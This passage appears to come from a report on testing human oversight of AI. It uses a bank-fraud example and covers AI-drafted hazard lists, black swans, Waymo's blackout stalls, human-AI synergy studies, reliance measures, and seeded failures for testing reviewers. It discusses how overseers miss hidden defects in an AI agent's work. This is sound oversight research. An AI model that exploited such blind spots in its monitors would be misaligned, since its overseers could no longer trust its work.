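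Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool itself, then searched the results for 29 safety principles, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A pair that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered 26 of them and a weaker pair covered 15, so better models evidently find more. But the search relied on matching words, and eight of the principles came from an earlier STPA of the same kind of tool, so the study did not test the models against hazards that later caused accidents.

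Even a good AI draft could make the final list of hazards worse if people read it first. Siddique argues that reviewers spend their time checking the hazards in the draft instead of looking for missing ones, think about the system in the draft's terms, and doubt any hazard that only they have thought of. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis.

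Suppose an employee working alone would find 60% of the hazards and an AI system would find 50%. If they work separately and their findings are independent, their combined list will contain 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Now suppose the employee reads the AI system's list first, which leads them to find only 20% of the hazards it missed. The combined list will contain 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%, the same share the employee would have found alone.

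Siddique's paper is theoretical, and its estimate that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking does not come from an experiment. The concern is still plausible, because an AI agent strongly influenced professional analysts in Anthropic's trial. The remedy is easy to apply. Staff can write their own list before asking the AI system for additions, or staff and the system can write separate lists that someone then merges.

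### Black swans as misperceived events

The term "black swan" often refers to a rare disaster that nobody expected. People usually attribute black swans to a change in the world, but Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that they can also occur in an unchanging world, because people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

They define a black swan as a state-action pair, meaning a situation together with what someone does in it. At the bank, the situation might be that a criminal controls a supplier's email account and has sent new bank details, and the action is to pay the invoice. Let R be the true value of the pair, which is negative for a loss, u(R) the value that people perceive, and P its true probability. In simplified form, the pair is a black swan if

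R − u(R) < −C

perceived probability = 0, but 0 < P < ε

where C is a large number and ε is a small one. The first line means that the event is much worse than people think, and the second that they treat it as impossible although it does occasionally happen. If the bank would lose $5 million but its managers imagine a loss of $500,000, then R − u(R) is −$4.5 million. With C set at $1 million, the payment meets the first condition.

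Lee and colleagues then prove that as people gather more data, their estimates converge on the value of the world as they perceive it. Under certain conditions, this value differs from the true one by at least some minimum amount, however much data they gather. For example, if the bank records every unreported fraud as an honest payment, another million payments labelled the same way will make it more certain of the wrong answer.

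This suggests that foresight requires people to correct their view of the world. Lee and colleagues show that people need to do so more often when the misperception is larger or the events are more frequent. Ordinary experience may not prompt the correction. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that people rely on an AI system more after each satisfactory use, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this reliance. Hazard analysis can help because it makes a team write down a probability and a loss for events it had dismissed. For example, a manager who has to write "0%" as the probability of invoice fraud may reconsider.

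The theory is less helpful for events that nobody has imagined. It assumes that people's picture of the world contains every real situation, and it includes those they cannot perceive by giving them a probability of zero. A fraud that managers have dismissed is then mathematically the same as one that nobody has thought of, although in practice the first calls for a better estimate and the second for more imagination. The paper also proves what follows from misperception but does not measure how often it causes disasters.

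People can also give unlikely losses too much weight. In an example from Lee and colleagues, most people would pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. A team that lists possible disasters may likewise spend too much on the most vivid ones.

### Preparing for consequences

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* (2007) popularized the term, recommends concentrating on the consequences of rare events, which people can often know even when they cannot know the probabilities. The bank does not need to predict how criminals will steal $200 million in a weekend if its payment system requires a manager's approval to send more than $20 million to new accounts. The same cap limits losses from stolen passwords, a corrupt employee, a faulty update, and tricks that nobody has invented yet.

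This is the best answer to incomplete hazard lists. A team that misses 44% of the possible causes may still identify nearly all the ways a large sum can leave the bank, because there are far fewer such ways than causes.

The cap covers only consequences that the bank has thought to measure, and it will not stop a criminal who steals a little every day. Lee and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case becomes impractically cautious once it includes black swans. To rule out every large theft, a bank would have to stop making large payments.

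Causes also matter when the bank chooses the fallback. Phoning the customer works well if a criminal has stolen their password, but if a criminal has manipulated the customer, the customer will confirm the payment. The bank can set its cap without knowing the cause, but its staff need some idea of the likely causes to know what to ask on the phone.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer.

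Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The first lights failed at around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

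The consequences were serious in a few cases. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

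Requests to remote staff clearly contributed to the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that sometimes delayed answers and added to congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the regulator the same in January. Both accounts come from the company, and neither shows how many of the stops the backlog caused. In its filing, Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary traffic, other drivers and the wider congestion.

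Such a backlog can form suddenly. Suppose, as an invented example, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, nearly every car gets a prompt answer, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute. After 55 minutes, 550 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait more than 27 minutes. A referral system usually has enough staff for cases that arrive independently, but a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once.

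Waymo had thus anticipated the cause but not the consequence. It said the confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages. Waiting for an answer is a safe fallback for one car on a quiet street, but dangerous when many cars do it at once and an ambulance needs to get through.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, a trigger of the kind described above. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. This removes some human checks when driving is hardest, but those checks had already stopped working under those conditions.

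These changes are specific to blackouts. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. A plan for handling more requests than staff can answer would help in both blackouts and earthquakes. For example, cars that got no answer within a minute could pull over out of traffic. An earthquake might also block the roads and cut the mobile network, so the plan would have to work without any remote staff.

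### People and AI as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. This matters mainly for the third step, choosing which scenarios to prepare for. If the bank wants to know how likely criminals are to attack its new product this year, it should probably ask an AI system as well as its own staff, and it has little reason to assume the staff will be more accurate.

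Forecasting contests are a poor test of skill with very small probabilities. A common scoring rule penalises forecasters by the square of the distance between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event does not happen, the penalty is 0.000001 points for a forecast of 0.1% and even less for a forecast of 0.001%, so the score hardly distinguishes them. But if the event would trigger a $5 million payment, the expected loss is $5,000 at a probability of 0.1% and $50 at 0.001%.

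Contestants also answer questions that someone else has written. The hardest part of anticipating scenarios is thinking of the questions, such as whether criminals could fill the review queue and wait four hours. People and AI systems that answer questions well may not be good at finding them. A fair test would have experienced staff and current AI systems separately list the hazards of the same new product, then compare both lists with what went wrong over the following years.

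As with overrides, people's clearest advantage for now is private information. An AI system with the product's specifications can find the four-hour rule as easily as an employee can, and may check every combination of rules more thoroughly. But it will not learn from any document that investigators open the easy cases first on Friday afternoons, or that the duty manager's phone has no signal in the basement.

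## How the designs are compared

To choose between extra reviewers, phone calls and payment limits, the bank needs to know how many expensive frauds each would stop. Most experiments on people and AI measure how often the two together get ordinary cases right, which is easier. These experiments provide a fair amount of evidence about which designs work on average, but much less about rare failures.

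### Three baselines

Suppose the bank's investigators classify 70% of test payments correctly on their own, the model classifies 90% correctly, and investigators who see the model's advice get 85% right. The advice has helped the investigators, but the bank would make fewer errors if it let the model decide alone.

An experiment needs to measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Researchers call the result *augmentation* if the pair does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it does better than either one alone. Augmentation is a sensible goal if the law requires a person to decide. An organisation that is free to use either one alone has reason to combine them only if doing so produces synergy or another benefit, such as fewer disasters.

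*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Results differed widely between kinds of experiment.

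| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

One team used the same set-up for two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

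In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain. The figure of −0.23 therefore mostly reflects cases where people accept or override single decisions, and it provides almost no evidence about monitors, calibrators or scenario planners.

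The experiments are also old, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the second difference to 0.20.

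Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include a measurement of the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss is based on a small part of the research. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also criticizes the field for mostly comparing people who have AI with people who don't, rather than measuring the AI alone. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, but other features of those experiments could explain this.

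Synergy can occur even when the people are much weaker than the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly, while human-AI teams answered 81.7% correctly. Someone who could pick the best AI on the team for each question would have scored about 75%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why results differ so much. In its model, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is, how much its information overlaps with the person's, and how well the person accounts for that overlap. Depending on these factors, the best choice can be the person alone, the AI alone or the two together.

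In all these averages, a missed $5 million fraud counts the same as a missed $50 fraud. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that including people may be worthwhile if they reduce rare but very harmful errors, even when AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They recommend measures that weight each kind of error by how much harm it does.

### Whether people follow the right advice

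Accuracy also does not show whether people followed the AI in the right cases. To find out, experimenters often ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Two measures use the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first kept that answer although the AI was wrong.

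Suppose an investigator is wrong at first about 40 payments that the model gets right, and switches to the model's answer on 30 of them. The investigator's relative AI reliance is then 75%. The investigator is also right at first about 10 payments that the model gets wrong, but keeps the right answer on only four, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Someone who always followed the model's advice would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

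*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed standard for measuring reliance. Ten studies used an approach that can distinguish someone whom the AI misled from someone who had already made the same mistake. Another ten used an older approach that cannot, because it counts only how often the final answer followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and about a third used simulated advice instead of a real AI system.

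Both newer measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. A transfer by a manipulated customer may well be such a case, so a bank could improve both scores without stopping more of these frauds.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two mistakes that lower a person's results: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

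Suppose an investigator and the model disagree about 100 payments, the model is right about 70 of them, and the evidence on file is good enough to settle every disagreement. An ideal investigator would side with the model 70 times and make no errors. The real investigator sides with it 80 times and makes 26 errors. Ten of these errors come from following the model too often, since siding with it 80 times guarantees at least ten errors. The other 16 come from following it in the wrong cases.

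Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. They found that participants had followed the AI too often, but that this had only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their answers would have added very little, so no explanation or screen design could have made the human and AI together much better than the AI alone.

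### Outcomes that nobody sees

These measures require the right answer for every case, but outside a laboratory a decision can make that answer impossible to learn. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the earlier bail study, for example, nobody could see what detained defendants would have done if released. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

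Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how random assignment avoids part of this problem. They studied a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must deposit cash bail. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores each person's risk from their age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

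The method is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people.

| | Freed on a signature | Behaved well | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 760 | 605 | 155 |
| Judge with the recommendation | 750 | 600 | 150 |

Nobody knows how many of the people who had to post bail would have behaved well without it. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so each group should contain about the same number who would behave well if freed on a signature. Call this number G. The judge alone imposed bail needlessly on G − 605 people, and the judge with the recommendation did so on G − 600. G cancels out in the subtraction, so the recommendation led to five more needless bail decisions. It also prevented five cases of misconduct, so the total number of errors stayed the same.

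This works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant about a high risk score and the defendant then behaved differently, the comparison would no longer be fair.

In the real data, which covered 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it about six percentage points more often but had no detectable effect on how many errors they made. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

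Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. No group in the trial had its cases decided that way, and outcomes are missing whenever the algorithm would have freed someone on a signature but the judge imposed bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm would clearly have imposed needless bail more often than the judges did. Llama 3, an openly available language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same information, though newer models may do better.

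Whether the judges were better than the algorithm overall depends on how bad each error is. For new violent crime, the judges were clearly better if missing a dangerous person was no more than about three times as bad as a needless bail decision. If a miss was worse than that, the data could not show which was better. An organisation that worries about rare disasters will usually weigh misses that heavily.

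The result seems to contradict the bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. But the two studies covered different courts and algorithms, and the Wisconsin comparison tested one algorithm at one threshold. A stricter threshold causes more needless bail even if the algorithm's score ranks defendants well.

### Error rates and different priorities

Thresholds can also distort comparisons between people and machines. Suppose two investigators distinguish fraud from honest payments equally well, but one is more cautious. The cautious investigator catches 93% of frauds and flags 50% of honest payments, while the other catches 44% and flags 5%. On average, they catch 69% of frauds and flag 27.5% of honest payments.

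A model with the same ability as each investigator would catch 82% of frauds if its threshold were set to flag 27.5% of honest payments. It would appear much better than the average investigator, but only because averaging people with different thresholds makes them look less able than any of them is.

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, found that Chinese doctors used very different thresholds when judging which couples had a high risk of a problem pregnancy. On average, the doctors flagged 24% of the couples who turned out to have no problem, but some flagged almost everyone and others almost nobody.

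Feng and colleagues compared each doctor with the model at every possible threshold. They replaced only the 46% of doctors for whom there was strong statistical evidence that the model was better. On new data, this mix of doctors and model caught 47% more of the problem pregnancies than the doctors alone had, and its false alarm rate was 10% lower.

Their method assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to every patient, but a good fraud investigator should need less evidence to act on a larger payment. An investigator who phones about every $5 million payment but lets a $200 payment through on the same evidence will have a high false alarm rate on large payments. A manager who looks only at error rates might therefore replace the investigator who saves the bank the most money.

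### How many cases a rare failure requires

Researchers can answer useful questions about common errors with an experiment of a few hundred cases, but they need far more cases to study a failure that happens once in 100,000.

Earlier examples used the rule that a bank needs about 3/q clean cases to show that its failure rate is below q. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if the rate is exactly q. For 95% confidence, the bank needs enough clean cases to make this chance 5%:

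(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

n ≈ 3 / q

By the rule of three, the bank needs about 300,000 cases without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 cases. If it finds one failure, it needs about 474,000 cases in total.

The bank handles that many payments in a few months, but someone has to check whether each one was legitimate, since victims do not report every fraud. The system's true failure rate also has to be well below the target for the bank to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is one in 200,000, the bank has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 payments without a failure. For an 80% chance, the true rate has to be about one in 1.3 million. If the bank retrains its model halfway through, the earlier payments may no longer count.

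Comparing two designs takes even more data. Suppose design 1 catches 40% of expensive frauds and design 2 catches 60%. If p₁ and p₂ are these two rates and p is their average, the usual formula for the number of frauds each design must face is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The experiment therefore needs 97 frauds per design. With one expensive fraud in every 100,000 payments, each design would need 9.7 million payments, and the bank would need more than 19 years to compare the two. Distinguishing 50% from 60% would take about 390 frauds per design, or 78 years.

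### Planting failures

The bank can avoid the wait by using seeded failures, which are errors that testers insert on purpose to see whether anyone catches them. Testers could add invented frauds to the payments that investigators review, with a safeguard that stops any money from moving.

This makes tests far cheaper, but fraud is then more common in the tests than in reality. The table shows what it would take to test each design on 97 frauds, at $2 per review.

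| Share of payments that are expensive frauds | Payments to review per design | Cost per design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (natural rate) | 9,700,000 | $19.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97,000 | $194,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,700 | $19,400 |
| 1 in 2 | 194 | $388 |

The cheapest tests are the most misleading because of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Judging by the mammography experiment with planted cancers, a bank that tests its reviewers on a set of cases that is 50% fraud may measure 88% detection when they catch 70% or much less in daily work. The bank could test at two or three fraud rates to see how quickly detection falls, but it would still have to guess the detection rate when only one case in 100,000 is fraud.

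Planted failures can also favour the wrong design. A higher fraud rate makes reviewers more alert but does not affect a rule that automatically holds certain payments. If the reviewers and the rule do equally well in a test with many planted frauds, the rule will probably do better in real use, where fraud is rarer.

Several investigators should review the planted frauds, because if one person reviews all 97, the bank learns mainly about that person rather than about reviewers in general. The frauds should come from someone who does not know which rules the bank plans to use, since a tester who knows them may unconsciously plant frauds that the rules will catch.

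A test like this has to record which failures people catch, because how much they do and how confident they are don't reliably show it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent whose work contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied a lot.

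### Simulations, drills and near misses

Simulation is the natural way to test rules and software. The bank can run last year's ten expensive frauds through a copy of its system and count how many a new limit would have stopped. The count will overstate how well the limit works if its designer had studied those frauds. A fairer test would use one year's frauds to design the limit and the next year's to test it. Even then, criminals may change their methods once the limit is in place.

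Simulations of reviewers are less reliable than simulations of payments. If the bank simulates reviewers who catch 50% of frauds, the result follows from that assumption. The bank needs real reviewers to measure the share they actually catch.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing cannot cover everything AI agents might do, because agents can combine steps in more ways than anyone could list. They conclude that people must assess agents while the agents are working. This is a fair objection to relying on simulation alone, but it does not show that people will catch what simulation misses, so people's performance needs testing too.

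A drill tests what happens after someone has noticed a problem. The bank could simulate an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that 40 large payments are leaving for new accounts, and time how long staff take to suspend them. This might reveal that the duty manager doesn't answer the phone, or can't suspend a product without a password that only a colleague has. A review of single payments would find neither fault. If the staff know about the drill in advance, it still tests their equipment and authority, but not whether they would have recognised the problem.

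Near misses provide more data than disasters. Suppose that, besides the ten large frauds that succeed each year, another 50 fail for reasons unrelated to the bank's controls, such as a mistyped account number. The bank can work out whether each design would have caught these 50 too, which gives it 60 cases a year instead of ten. Near misses may differ from successful frauds, though, since a criminal who mistypes an account number may be less skilled in other ways. Trends in near misses are also hard to interpret, because if reports double, the danger may have grown or staff may have become more willing to report.

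### What each design is worth to the bank

Even without a perfect experiment, the bank can calculate how well each design must work to be worth its cost. As before, the model passes 989,110 payments a year, ten of which are frauds of $5 million each. The costs and detection rates below are invented.

Suppose the bank pays people to review every passed payment, at $2 each, which costs about $2 million. If the reviewers also wrongly block 1% of the legitimate payments, and each of these costs $300 in staff time and lost business, that adds about $3 million, for a total of $4.9 million. The $300 is much more than the $20 phone call in earlier examples because the payment doesn't go through. The ten frauds cost $50 million, so the review pays for itself if it catches about 10% of them, or one a year.

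The bank could instead limit first payments to suppliers' changed accounts, as the scenario planner suggested. The limit would cost $1 million a year in phone calls and delays, and would stop six of the ten frauds. The table compares these options with two others. One is to check the explanations of all flagged payments, also at $2 each. The other is the earlier referral rule, under which the bank makes a $20 phone call about each of 2,000 large payments and catches half of the expensive frauds.

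| Design | Yearly cost | Expensive frauds stopped | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check explanations of flagged payments | $0.02 million | 0 | −$0.02 million |
| Review all passed payments, catching 10% | $4.9 million | 1 | $0.1 million |
| Review all passed payments, catching 50% | $4.9 million | 5 | $20.1 million |
| Phone about 2,000 large payments | $0.04 million | 5 | $25.0 million |
| Limit based on a scenario | $1 million | 6 | $29.0 million |
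| Limit and phone calls, working independently | $1.04 million | 8 | $39.0 million |

Explanation reviewers never see these frauds. The reviewers may help to release honest payments, but the table leaves out that benefit. It also leaves out the 90 smaller frauds, some of which the full review would catch.

Reviewing everything is a reasonable investment by itself, because the reviewers need to catch only one fraud in ten to justify it. But to match the limit, they would have to catch 68% of the frauds. The radiologists did about that well when 1% of images showed cancer, but the bank's reviewers would be looking for one expensive fraud in about 99,000 payments.

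The bank can combine designs, so it should also consider what each one adds to the others. If the limit is already in place, only four expensive frauds remain. A full review would then have to catch about 25% of those to pay for itself, and they may be the harder ones to spot. Phone calls are cheap enough to add anyway, but they may add less than the table implies. If the four remaining frauds all involve manipulated customers who confirm the payment on the phone, the calls will stop none of them, and the limit and calls together will stop six frauds instead of eight.

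The least certain number in the calculation is the estimate that the limit stops six frauds a year. The bank can't easily check it, because even if the limit stops 60% of frauds in the long run, it will stop between four and eight in about 90% of years. But the limit pays for itself if it stops one expensive fraud every five years, so the estimate could be 30 times too high before the bank lost money.

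The bank could also set a reliability target for its decisions and compare how much human work each option needs to reach it. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called READY that does this for AI systems. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown.

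### Testing several roles on the same failures

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment in which reviewers, monitors, calibrators and scenario planners all faced the same rare failures. No recent study of AI oversight seems to have done this, though older research on aviation or industrial control may include something similar. Gaube and colleagues name the evaluation of oversight as one of the field's open questions.

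*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in content moderation that compared human control exercised before the model went into use with the AI alone and with manual moderation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four ways software developers oversee AI agents: they set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs, and review the result. An experimenter could give four groups of developers the same agent with the same planted defects and restrict each group to one of these methods.

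In a similar experiment at the bank, every team could get a copy of the payment system and the same budget, say $200,000 of staff time. One team would spend it on reviewing payments, another on watching totals and alarms, another on correcting probabilities and thresholds, and another on scenarios and limits. A separate group would design the frauds and keep them secret until the teams had finished preparing. The experimenters would then add up the money each team lost to fraud and the cost of delaying honest payments.

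Such an experiment would need more than 97 frauds per role. A reviewer may catch one invoice fraud and miss the next, so each fraud provides some new information. But a planner's rule about changed bank details will probably stop nearly all frauds of that type or none of them. If the 97 frauds were of only five types, a team of planners would face about five independent tests. The experiment would therefore need many teams and many types of fraud, including some that the bank's staff had never seen.
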